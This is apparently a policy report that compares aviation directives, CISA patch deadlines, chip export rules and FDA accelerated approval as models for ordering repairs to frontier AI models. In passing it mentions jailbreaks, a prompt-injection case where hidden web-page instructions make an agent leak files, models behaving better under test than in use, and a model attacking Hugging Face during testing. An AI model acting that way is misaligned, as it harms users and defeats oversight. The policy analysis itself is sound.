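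Whoever operates an aircraft must comply with any airworthiness directive that covers it, even if the aircraft has been modified. A directive may require an inspection, a repair or a limit on how pilots fly, and an airline that ignores it breaks the law again on every flight. Anyone may propose a different remedy or deadline that gives an acceptable level of safety, but may use it only once an FAA manager approves. The FAA can therefore accept a better repair for one airline without rewriting the directive for all airlines.

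The FAA doesn't have to prove that the fault caused a crash or that the manufacturer did anything wrong. Much of its evidence comes from manufacturers, which must report certain failures and defects within 24 hours of establishing that they occurred. Relying on manufacturers for evidence risks giving them undue influence. A draft revision of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual* allows staff to ask manufacturers and airlines for technical facts but forbids them to show outsiders any draft text, because sharing a draft could look like a request for approval and would give some companies extra time to prepare objections. Once work on a directive has formally begun, staff must also disclose conversations about its substance in the public file. An AI regulator that relies on developers for its evidence could easily adopt the same rules.

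### Skipping notice and comment

Airworthiness directives are ordinary federal rules, so they normally go through notice and comment. The FAA can skip this step for good cause, meaning that advance comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. For dangerous defects, the FAA finds comment impracticable because people could die while it waited. It finds comment unnecessary for minor corrections and for aircraft types that nobody has registered in the United States.

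The FAA generally doesn't use the third ground for directives. It covers cases where advance notice would defeat a rule's purpose, such as when announcing financial controls early would set off a panic. This ground might suit some AI findings better than aviation ones, because announcing a month in advance that a jailbreak needs fixing could encourage attackers to look for it.

An agency that claims good cause has to justify it. According to the FAA manual, staff must explain the urgency in the published directive and set a compliance time that matches it. Skipping a month of comments would be hard to defend if the directive gave airlines two years to comply. The agency's own delay does not count as good cause. The FAA also takes comments after an emergency directive takes effect and may amend it in response.

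People harmed by a directive can challenge it in court. Judges ask whether the record supports the agency's facts, whether its policy conclusions are reasonable and how well it explained them. They can overturn the directive or make the agency start again. To accept that an agency had good cause to skip public comment, the federal appeals court in Washington looks for evidence that the delay itself would be harmful. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), it accepted the danger of further terrorist attacks as good cause for the FAA to skip comment on a rule for revoking the licences of foreign pilots whom security officials considered a threat. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), it struck down an emergency rule on diesel engines because the Environmental Protection Agency had mainly wanted to help one manufacturer that couldn't meet an emissions standard, which the court did not consider an emergency.

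### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX 8, a new version of Boeing's most popular airliner. Investigators found that one of its two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, had given false readings. Flight control software called MCAS used only one sensor at a time. When that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down as the pilots tried to pull up. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

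Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day, nine days after the crash, as AIN's *Emergency AD Addresses Faulty Sensors in Boeing 737 Max* (2018) reported. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), the version published on 6 December, gave operators three days to add a warning and an emergency procedure to the flight manual. The FAA estimated an hour's work for each of the 45 aircraft registered in the United States, at $85 per aircraft, or $3,825 in all. It found good cause to issue the directive before taking comments because the fault could make an aircraft hard to control and cause it to hit the ground, and it accepted comments until 22 January 2019.

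The FAA described the directive as "interim action" and wrote that it might consider further rulemaking if it later identified a final remedy, but it set no date for deciding. On 3 December, FAA specialists estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it was not corrected. The public learned of the estimate only a year later, when a House committee released it.

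The FAA allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The estimate covered several decades and a future fleet of thousands, while fewer than 400 aircraft were in service, so the risk over the next few months would have looked much smaller than the total. The FAA also expected the new procedure to help pilots in the meantime. But on 10 March 2019, 123 days after the directive, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

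China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the EU did so on 12 March. The FAA at first said it had no basis for a grounding. On 13 March it prohibited flights by US airlines and in US airspace, after satellite data and wreckage evidence pointed to similarities with the Lion Air crash. It issued the order under a separate emergency power, and the order took effect immediately. The US grounding came three days after the second crash but 135 days after the first.

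In August 2020 the FAA proposed a new directive, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), to replace the one from 2018. It had decided that the fault needed a final correction. Before an aircraft could carry passengers again, its operator had to:

- install new flight control software;
- install new software for the cockpit displays;
- put revised procedures in the flight manual;
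- change the routing of the wires that control the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that MCAS moved;
- test the angle-of-attack sensors;
- complete a test flight.

The new flight control software compares the two sensors and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly. The FAA also required new pilot training, including time in a simulator. It lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 616 days, and issued the final directive at the same time.

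This second directive went through notice and comment in about three and a half months, compared with four years for an average US rule. The FAA could take that time because the aircraft were grounded. The grounding also gave Boeing a strong reason to produce a repair, because the company was losing money every day until the FAA approved one.

### Why the first directive failed

The 2018 directive relied on pilots to recognise the fault and respond within seconds, and did not change the software. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in September 2019 that Boeing's assumptions about pilots had not adequately allowed for the many other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. The Ethiopian Airlines crew cut the electric power to the stabiliser, as the procedure required, but at their speed the air pressed on the tail so hard that they couldn't move the stabiliser back by hand.

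The FAA acted quickly partly because it based the directive on Boeing's analysis, and it issued the directive a day after Boeing's own bulletin. This was reasonable for a first response, since nobody else understood the software as well and investigators had only begun their work. But Boeing had designed MCAS on an optimistic assumption about how pilots would react, and the directive's remedy relied on the same assumption.

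The FAA was right not to wait. Pilots were better off knowing about the fault in November than learning of it from an investigation a year later, and the directive cost almost nothing. The more serious mistake came in the next four months, when nobody was obliged to reconsider the interim measure, tell the airlines or set a deadline for the software, despite an estimate of 15 crashes. If the directive had required the FAA to choose between a mandatory repair and a grounding within 60 days, the agency would have had to decide by 6 January, two months before the second crash. Officials might still have kept the aircraft flying, but they would have had to justify that decision in light of the estimate.

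### CISA's deadlines for software flaws

CISA protects the computers of US civilian agencies. Since 2021 it has kept the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of software flaws that attackers are known to have used. Its directive *BOD 26-04*, issued on 10 June 2026, sets repair deadlines according to how dangerous a flaw is. CISA was responding partly to attackers' use of AI, which may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attack on unpatched computers. The directive also reflects priorities in the executive order that President Trump signed the week before.

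A binding operational directive (BOD) is an instruction to federal agencies. Congress has authorised these directives by statute and requires agencies to obey them. They don't apply to national security systems or to certain military and intelligence systems. CISA can issue them without notice and comment because they instruct other parts of the government, not the public.

The duty to repair is fixed in advance, so a new flaw needs no new rule. The deadline depends on four questions:

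- Can outsiders reach the vulnerable computer from the internet?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give partial or total control of the computer?

CISA publishes answers to the last three for every flaw that has an official identification number. The agency that owns the computer has to answer the first. VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* gives an example for each level of urgency:

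| Deadline | Typical case |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | Attackers are already using the flaw, and it gives total control |
| 3 days | The computer is exposed to the internet, and an automated attack gives total control |
| 14 days | Most other flaws in the catalogue |
| 60 days | The flaw gives partial control of a less exposed computer |
| Next planned upgrade | The lowest-risk flaws |

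Suppose CISA adds a flaw in a remote-access server to the catalogue at 9 am on a Monday. An agency has 40 of these servers connected to the internet, and an attacker can use an automated tool to take full control of them. The flaw meets all four criteria, so the agency must fix every server by 9 am on Thursday and check whether anyone has already broken in.

Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out the timetable that CISA's guidance recommends for such cases. By 11 am on Monday, the agency should have recognised the urgency and called in its response team. Over the next 22 hours it should save evidence, install the patch and begin isolating the affected servers. It needs to copy data in memory before it patches, because switching a server off would erase traces of an intruder. On Tuesday and Wednesday it should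 look for unauthorised access, and by Thursday morning it should have a report.

If no one had yet exploited this flaw, the agency would still have had three days to patch the servers, but it wouldn't have had to search for intruders. The deadline can also change. If the agency took the servers off the internet on Monday afternoon, for example, it might get more time to patch them. The system is adaptive in that new facts change the agency's duty under criteria that CISA published beforehand.

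### Whether agencies can meet the deadlines

Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new deadlines, so there is no record of compliance yet. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws needed repair within three days, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. CISA expects agencies to save enough time on minor flaws to deal with the urgent ones. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

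The earlier system, which began in 2021, usually gave agencies two weeks to repair a newly discovered flaw once CISA had listed it. SecurityWeek notes that agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline. The available figures don't measure how well federal agencies complied, because they cover organisations generally, most of which had no duty to follow the list. The telecommunications company Verizon found that these organisations fully repaired only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that a full repair took a median of 43 days. The figures show that publishing a list of flaws that attackers are using is not enough to get most of them fixed quickly, and that a three-day limit is very ambitious.

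The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "bordering on unrealistic". It also points out that the directive does not address flaws that have no patch, or the time between attackers first using a flaw and CISA listing it. Agencies that have severe difficulty installing a particular patch are supposed to contact CISA, which leaves the difficult cases to negotiation.

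CISA can impose BOD 26-04 only on federal agencies, but it recommends the same approach to everyone else. Some private companies will still have to follow it because they sell to the government. CISA has told agencies to review their contracts. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, will require matching rules by 7 December, according to its 16 June notice (FedRAMP, 2026).

### The November 2026 rule on AI chips

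In November the Commerce Department used a different shortcut, an interim final rule on remote access to supercomputing. Its export control bureau, BIS, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. But the bureau's old advisory opinions on cloud services did not treat renting out computing power as an export, so a Chinese company could legally train a model on chips in a Malaysian data centre even if it was not allowed to buy those chips, as Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The same opinions also cast doubt on the June order against Anthropic.

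On 19 November BIS narrowed this gap with an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and is open to comment afterwards. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is the combined performance of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high, but there is an exception for American companies.

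The timing suggests that politics helped prompt the rule. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier, after reports about his personal conduct and his ties to a Chinese business associate, though he has since returned to the post. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But the scandal cannot explain most of the rule's contents, because officials don't write 132 pages of technical regulations in a few days. Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited", and BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work. The problem had been apparent for years, though the scandal may have determined when the rule came out.

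BIS did not need to show good cause. It relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). One provision of that Act, 50 USC 4821, exempts most export control decisions from notice and comment and from the ordinary provisions for judicial review. To skip notice and comment, the FAA has to explain why a defect is too dangerous to wait, and a court can test its explanation. BIS can skip notice and comment even when there is no emergency, and a company that objects has fewer grounds on which to sue. The remaining grounds include claims that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

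Companies can still object in writing until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies the threshold for computing power and the way BIS adds up capacity across linked data centres as possible subjects for comment. The law firm also considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of past data centre projects contestable. BIS may revise the rule after reading the comments, but by then many data centres will have spent money complying with the first version.

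The same rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips from January 2025. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies couldn't be sure which parts still applied. The repeal also removed the export category for AI model weights. BIS has therefore given up the most obvious general rule for restricting a model like Mythos 5, although it can still send a letter to an individual company.

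### What a repair order for AI models would need

An AI regulator with powers like the FAA's would first need an agreed definition of a defect. Every frontier model probably has some jailbreak, so a jailbreak alone can't count as a defect. Officials could instead adapt CISA's four questions and ask of each jailbreak whether the public can use the affected model, whether anyone has used the technique in a real attack, whether a simple program can apply it, and whether it unlocks one narrow task or many dangerous ones. Anthropic and its partners are drafting a scale with similar criteria, but it has no deadlines. Under CISA's system, a public body publishes most of the answers, and the vendor of the faulty software doesn't set its own deadline.

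One of CISA's criteria is that someone has already exploited the flaw. Waiting for that is acceptable when there are thousands of flaws and most attacks do limited damage, but it would be reckless for a jailbreak that helps people make biological weapons. The aviation standard is more useful for such dangers because the FAA can act on an unsafe condition before it causes an accident. Officials would still need to agree on which test results show an unsafe condition, which Anthropic and the government disputed in June.

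The FAA's concept of a type design applies well to copies of one model. Two copies with identical weights and safeguards share weaknesses more reliably than two aircraft of the same type do. If a company has trained its copy further, the regulator could follow the rule for modified aircraft and apply the order anyway, while letting the company propose another remedy. Models from other developers are separate designs, but the same jailbreak may work on them. Testers could try it on a dozen rival models in an afternoon, so one finding could lead to orders for all the vulnerable models within days. The June letter to Anthropic covered only Anthropic's models.

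An order to fix a defect also does little unless a fix is available. Anthropic had its new classifier for Fable 5 ready within weeks of the June order. Like the first 737 MAX directive, the classifier dealt with a known problem without removing the underlying weakness, since another technique might still get through. A regulator could accept such a fix on condition that outside testers try to break it within, say, 30 days, and that officials then confirm, tighten or lift the order. A fixed review date would matter even more for AI than it did for Boeing, because the developer may replace the model before anyone does the review.

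When no repair exists, the regulator needs a way to reduce the danger in the meantime. The FAA can ground an aircraft, and an agency can take a server off the internet. A developer could switch off the dangerous ability, limit it to customers with verified identities, or withdraw the model. The proportionate response depends on the finding, but if withdrawal were the only option, officials would hesitate to order it for anything less than a catastrophe.

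Finally, someone has to know who runs the model. The FAA has a register of aircraft, and CISA makes agencies identify every computer that outsiders can reach. A closed model served by its developer hardly needs a register, because the developer can install one repair for all its users. Copies held by cloud companies and large customers need more attention, and the developer could keep a list of them. Nobody has such a list for open models, which anyone can download. Checks on large data centres, like those in the November chip rule, would find companies that serve a model to millions of people but miss an attacker who runs a single copy on a few chips.

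Airlines want their aircraft to be safe and federal agencies want to keep intruders out, so both have their own reasons to comply with an order to fix a defect. A criminal who runs an open model, by contrast, wants the safeguards to fail and will not install the repair. The duty would have to fall on the developer, before it releases the weights, and on the companies that host copies for others.

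CISA could probably start without a new law, because its directives already cover the software that federal agencies use. It could list serious flaws in AI models and give agencies a few days to install the developer's fix or disconnect the model. Developers sell much the same models to everyone, so a fix made for the government would often protect other customers too. Such a directive would work best for flaws that endanger the user, such as one that lets hidden instructions in a web page make an AI agent leak confidential files. It would do much less to stop people who misuse a model on purpose, because CISA can tell an agency to stop using a model but cannot order the developer to stop selling it.

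## Conditional approval of medicines and what it would mean for AI models

The FAA and CISA order repairs after someone has found a defect. Medicines regulators can approve a promising drug before the evidence is complete and require the manufacturer to supply the rest while patients are already taking it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done this since 1992 under its accelerated approval programme. A regulator of frontier models would similarly have to base its decisions on early, imperfect tests and rely on companies to finish the testing later.

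### Approval on an early indicator

A company normally has to show the FDA that its drug helps patients live longer or improves how they feel or function, which can take years when a disease progresses slowly. Under accelerated approval, the FDA may instead rely on a surrogate endpoint, such as a laboratory result or a shrinking tumour, that is "reasonably likely to predict" a real benefit (*Expedited Program for Serious Conditions*, 2024). The disease must be serious, and the drug must offer something that existing treatments do not. The company then has to complete a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the accelerated approval to regular approval if the trial shows a benefit, and can withdraw it if the trial does not.

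Some early indicators predict a drug's benefits much better than others. Many different kinds of drugs that lower blood pressure also reduce strokes, so the FDA accepts lower blood pressure as evidence even for regular approval. However, a drug that brings down a fever may do nothing to the infection causing it. Doctors also expected drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats or raised "good" cholesterol to protect the heart, but they did not protect it as expected.

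Regulators can also come to trust an indicator over time. The FDA used to give HIV drugs accelerated approval if they suppressed the virus for 24 weeks, and then asked for 48 weeks of suppression as confirmation. It now accepts the shorter-term effect for regular approval. However, the FDA advises against accelerated approval where a proper confirmatory trial would be infeasible, because the uncertainty would then never end.

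The EU has a similar permission called conditional marketing authorisation, which lasts one year. The company must apply for renewal six months before the authorisation expires, and the European Medicines Agency then reassesses the drug and checks whether the company has met its obligations. An American accelerated approval has no end date, so it continues unless the FDA acts to end it. The two systems differ less in practice than this suggests, because an EU authorisation stays valid while a timely renewal application is pending and the European Commission can renew it repeatedly.

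### How often companies confirm the benefit

Edward Cliff and colleagues at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital studied cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2023, counting each use of a drug separately. Of the 46 uses that had been on the market for at least five years, the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, companies had withdrawn 22%, and trials were still running for 15%, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). Only 43% of the 46 had shown a clinical benefit, so the FDA must have given regular approval to at least nine uses that had not.

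The FDA often accepted a second early indicator as confirmation of the first. Of the 48 conversions to regular approval in the study, 40% were based on longer survival and 44% on the time before the cancer grew or the patient died. Most of the others relied on tumour shrinkage, and in one case the confirmatory trial had a negative result. Cliff warned that the FDA gives up much of its leverage at conversion, because it is then harder to get further trials finished or withdraw the drug.

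A longer study, *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, covers 167 cancer drug uses given accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 61% of them to full approval, 19% had been withdrawn and 20% were unresolved. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8 years. An AI developer releasing a model every 76 days would release about 15 models in the median time to conversion.

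In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department found that a third of all drugs with accelerated approval had not completed their confirmatory trials, and a third of those were past the planned date (BioPharma Dive). Four were more than five years late (Medical Economics). From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent over $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials (CenterWatch, *New Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say*).

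Some trial delays have innocent causes, such as a change in the standard treatment or in the drug's owner. But a company can sell its drug at full price during the delay, and finishing the trial might end those sales. Researchers quoted by HCPLive concluded that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays".

Early access has also helped many patients. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimate that it gave Medicare patients about 76,000 additional years of life between 2012 and 2022, at an extra cost of $20.1 billion. Of roughly 179,000 patients, only 45% received drugs for uses that lengthened survival, and 17% received drugs for uses that companies later withdrew. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the years gained, and a regulator that insisted on full proof would have delayed them along with the failures. The estimates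 involve some extrapolation, since the researchers used one insurer's claims to work out which patients had taken a drug for which cancer.

### Makena, 2011 to 2023

Makena is a hormone injection that doctors gave to pregnant women who had already given birth prematurely. The trial behind its approval had 463 participants. Of the women who received the hormone, 36.3% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% of those on a placebo (*Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate in women*). The FDA considered fewer early births reasonably likely to mean healthier babies, and on 3 February 2011 it approved Makena on the condition that the manufacturer run a confirmatory study.

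The results came in 2019, long after they were due. Makena had neither prevented premature births nor improved the health of newborns. The FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 that year to recommend withdrawal, and in October 2020 FDA staff formally proposed it. Covis, which by then owned the drug, requested a hearing, and it took place two years later. Both sides and members of the public presented their cases over three days. One question was whether some groups of women might still benefit. This time the advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal.

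In March 2023, Covis agreed to withdraw Makena voluntarily but asked for time to use up its stocks and let patients finish their treatment. The FDA refused (BioPharma Dive) and ended the approval on 6 April with immediate effect. This was the first time the agency had formally forced such a drug off the market, because in earlier cases companies had complied once the FDA made its intentions clear (Fortune, 2023).

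The FDA had no quick way to withdraw Makena, even though it could approve it quickly. It took about four years to act on the failed trial, and its own staff were formally seeking withdrawal for two and a half of those years. The close first vote gave the FDA some reason for caution, but it is hard to justify waiting two years for a three-day hearing. Makena stayed on sale throughout those four years. More than 310,000 women received it over 12 years, at a list price of $855 per weekly injection, according to Fierce Pharma's *Covis finally pulls preterm birth drug Makena after 12-year accelerated approval odyssey*. Its possible side effects included blood clots and depression.

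### What Congress changed in 2022

Congress reformed the programme in December 2022, while the Makena case was still open. More than a year after approval, some companies had not enrolled any patients in a confirmatory trial or settled its design (Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*). The FDA can now require the trial to be under way before it approves the drug, and it intends to do so with limited exceptions. According to Clinical Leader (2026), trials that start before approval are more likely to finish on time.

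By the date of approval, the FDA must also specify conditions for the trial, which may include enrolment targets and a completion date. The company reports its progress about every 180 days, and the FDA publishes the information. The FDA can use a faster withdrawal procedure on any of four grounds:

- the company fails to pursue the trial with due diligence;
- the trial fails to confirm the benefit;
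- other evidence shows that the drug has not proved safe or effective;
- the company spreads false or misleading promotional material.

The law no longer requires a full hearing like Makena's, but the company still receives an explanation. It can also meet with the FDA's commissioner or a delegate, and appeal in writing to someone who did not take part in the proposal. The public can comment, and the company can ask for an advisory committee if none has yet considered the matter.

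The FDA used the new procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for a blood cancer, after its advisers voted 14 to 2 that the benefits did not outweigh the risks (FDA Law Blog's *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*). It proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and finalized the decision about seven months later, in February 2024. Makena took 30 months, but Pepaxto's manufacturer had already stopped selling the drug in the United States and so had less to lose.

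Withdrawing a drug faster cannot make up for a poor decision to approve it. In a later review of 24 accelerated approvals, the inspector general had concerns about three. The FDA had granted all three despite doubts among its own reviewers or outside advisers (HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*). Two of those drugs are now off the market.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

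In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine whether approval regulation would suit frontier models. They define it as a system in which a regulator requires tests and can refuse the next step based on the results. The two powers reinforce each other. A company tests more than it otherwise would because it cannot sell without permission, and it has a reason to be honest because it will soon need the same regulator's permission for another product.

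Conditional approval depends on a fixed product. A drug's molecule stays the same, so the FDA can pool data from thousands of patients. An AI developer or its customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and either change can alter the risk. It is then unclear whether the altered model needs new approval, or how much regulators can learn about one version from an incident with another.

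Drug regulators can also usually assume that a product does little harm before people take it. An AI model can be dangerous before its release, because someone could steal its weights or the model could cause damage during testing, as an OpenAI model did when it attacked Hugging Face. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval before a large training run. That would address the danger before release, but the regulator would have no test results for the new model and could judge only the company's plans and security.

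The hardest condition to meet is having adequate tests. Drug regulators know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and trials are often large enough to estimate how common they are. Trials like these can't show how often an AI model would cause a catastrophe, and some possible harms may not have occurred to anyone. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, covers only the scenarios they think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

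The regulator must also know that the tests took place. Companies have to register experimental drugs with the FDA before trying them on people, whereas AI developers can test in private and may not record the results. Even the FDA struggles to get studies finished after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

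Finally, the regulator must be able to find developers who ignore it. That is feasible while frontier training requires enormous data centres that only a few companies can afford. It would become harder if better algorithms made training cheap or if developers moved to countries with weaker rules.

Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles to approving AI models this way are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, but they do not conclude that approval is impossible. Under a 1906 law, US officials could inspect medicines and remove them from the market but could not block most of them in advance. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and Congress did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962. AI regulators could likewise learn what to measure from registration and incident reporting. Carpenter and Ezell concede that this gradual approach has a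 serious weakness, because the worst AI risks may leave no chance to learn from a mistake.

The argument about incentives may apply even better to AI than to medicines. A developer that releases a model every 76 days would return to the regulator within weeks, so a reputation for concealing results would soon hurt it. Conditional approval also makes the lack of established indicators less of an obstacle. The regulator can start with a test that is reasonably likely to predict danger, provided it has a practical way to check the prediction before many people use the model.

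### A conditional permission for a frontier model

Suppose a developer has trained a model that finds software vulnerabilities better than most human experts, and Congress has given an agency the power to approve such models. Before release, the agency runs its capability tests and gives an independent team two weeks to attack the safeguards. The team finds no serious jailbreak, but two weeks is too short to be confident. The agency could then grant a limited permission on these terms:

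| Term | Rule in this example |
|---|---|
| Product | One version of the model, with its safeguards and connected tools |
| Users | 20,000 people at 200 vetted organisations |
| Access | Only through the developer's servers, with records of use |
| Further study | Independent testers start before release and continue for 45 days |
| Reports | Serious incidents and new jailbreaks within 72 hours; progress every two weeks |
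| Review | The agency decides by day 60 |
| Expiry | Day 90, if the developer has not delivered the study |
| Withdrawal | The agency can suspend access at once, with written reasons and a hearing within 10 days |

The Commerce Department improvised something similar to conditional approval in June 2026, when "more than 100 American institutions" regained access to Mythos 5 before the public regained access to Fable 5 (*The Once and Future Fable 5*). But it didn't require a study or set a review date or criteria for wider access.

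The agency would publish in advance how it will respond to the evidence:

| Evidence at the review | Decision |
|---|---|
| Testers get no dangerous help beyond what existing tools offer, and the records show no serious misuse | Allow general sale, with continued reporting |
| Testers find a narrow jailbreak, and a second team cannot get around the repair | Keep the same users for another 30 days |
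| The study is late without good reason | Refuse wider access and let the permission expire |
| A jailbreak unlocks many kinds of attack, and a second team confirms it | Suspend access until the developer repairs it |
| The developer has concealed an incident or falsified results | Withdraw the permission |

If the agency missed its review deadline, existing users could keep their access, as in the EU, but the developer could not add new ones. In an emergency, the agency could suspend access before the second team had finished and restore it if that team could not reproduce the result.

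The limit on users corrects a weakness in accelerated approval. A drug company can sell to the whole market for the approved use from the first day, so it has little to gain in that market from finishing the trial, and a bad result could end its sales. The AI developer would start with a small market and have to finish the study to reach the rest, so delay would cost it money.

Usage records are valuable but cannot replace the study. If none of the 20,000 users does serious harm, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 3 divided by 20,000, or 0.015%, with 95% confidence. Among 100 million users, that rate would still allow 15,000 to do serious harm. Vetted security staff are also less likely to misuse a model than the general public, so the testers have to behave like determined attackers. Medicine has a similar problem, since companies often run confirmatory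 trials on patients at a different stage of the disease.

This approach suits cyberattacks because testers can safely attack copies of real systems and measure how much the model helps. It suits biological weapons less well because nobody can ethically run the full experiment. The agency would have only early indicators, such as whether a model helps novices with harmless laboratory tasks. By the FDA's own standard, that is a reason not to grant conditional approval. The agency would have to require stronger safeguards from the start or keep the dangerous ability from the public indefinitely.

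Developers could fairly object that a 60-day review takes up most of the 76 days before their next model. The agency could accept evidence from earlier versions and repeat only the tests that a change might affect. It could also reserve the procedure for models above a capability threshold. Even so, some defenders would wait longer for a tool that could help them, and a two-month delay might matter if attackers already had something similar.

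Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), so the agency would have to finish its review before an open release. The design also leaves out models that a company uses only internally, which would need separate rules on security and incident reporting.

### Limits in US law

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the US government would need a new statute for this. It cites the major questions doctrine, which Legion relied on when it challenged the June order.

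Mark and Scher see slow rulemaking as the largest obstacle to approving AI models. If an agency needed notice and comment every time it changed a test, its tests would always be out of date. One solution is to put the main duty in the statute and the details in each approval. The FDA sets the conditions for confirmatory trials drug by drug, without a new regulation for each one. An AI agency could likewise add a newly discovered jailbreak to the tests for the next applicant. Competitors might then face different requirements, so the agency should publish its conditions, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

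A company may also have a right to a fair procedure before the government withdraws a permission. Mark and Scher consider this a minor obstacle but recommend that the law define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A permission for 200 organisations with a stated review date creates a much narrower expectation than an unlimited permission does.

The more fundamental objection is that licensing models restricts speech. The US Constitution's First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require permission before someone speaks or publishes. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that what a model writes is speech rather than conduct, and that protecting it is better than letting the government decide which answers AI may give. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*,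 Londono (2026) warns that officials' power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected expression.

The nearest precedent is from the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program that the government treated as a weapon requiring an export licence. A federal court agreed with him in 1996 that his source code was speech. On appeal, judges distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. Mark and Scher note that the case never produced a binding precedent.

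Model weights look more like object code than source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they function mainly as instructions for machines, whereas programmers use source code to exchange ideas. Model outputs are a harder case, because people use models to write and have a right to receive information. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* expects courts to apply intermediate scrutiny to many safety requirements. Under that test, the government must show that a rule serves an important interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. Preventing cyberattacks would probably qualify as an important interest, but testing a chatbot's political answers, as China does before registration, almost certainly would not.

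Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible because the protections would add little burden and would also guard against political misuse. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide promptly, allow quick access to a judge and bear the burden of proof. The AI agency could meet a similar standard by testing only for defined dangerous capabilities, keeping to its 60-day deadline and defending any refusal in court within days. It should also avoid dictating the contents of documents that describe a model's values, since Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argues that doing so raises First Amendment problems.

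The reporting duty could also face a challenge. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that compulsory disclosure may violate a company's right not to speak, and describes California as an early test case. Requiring a confidential report that a particular jailbreak worked on a particular date should be easier to defend than requiring a public statement of the company's opinions about risk. The agency could therefore require factual incident reports from the developer and publish its own assessment of them.

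## Emergency drug bans that expire, and the use of sunset clauses

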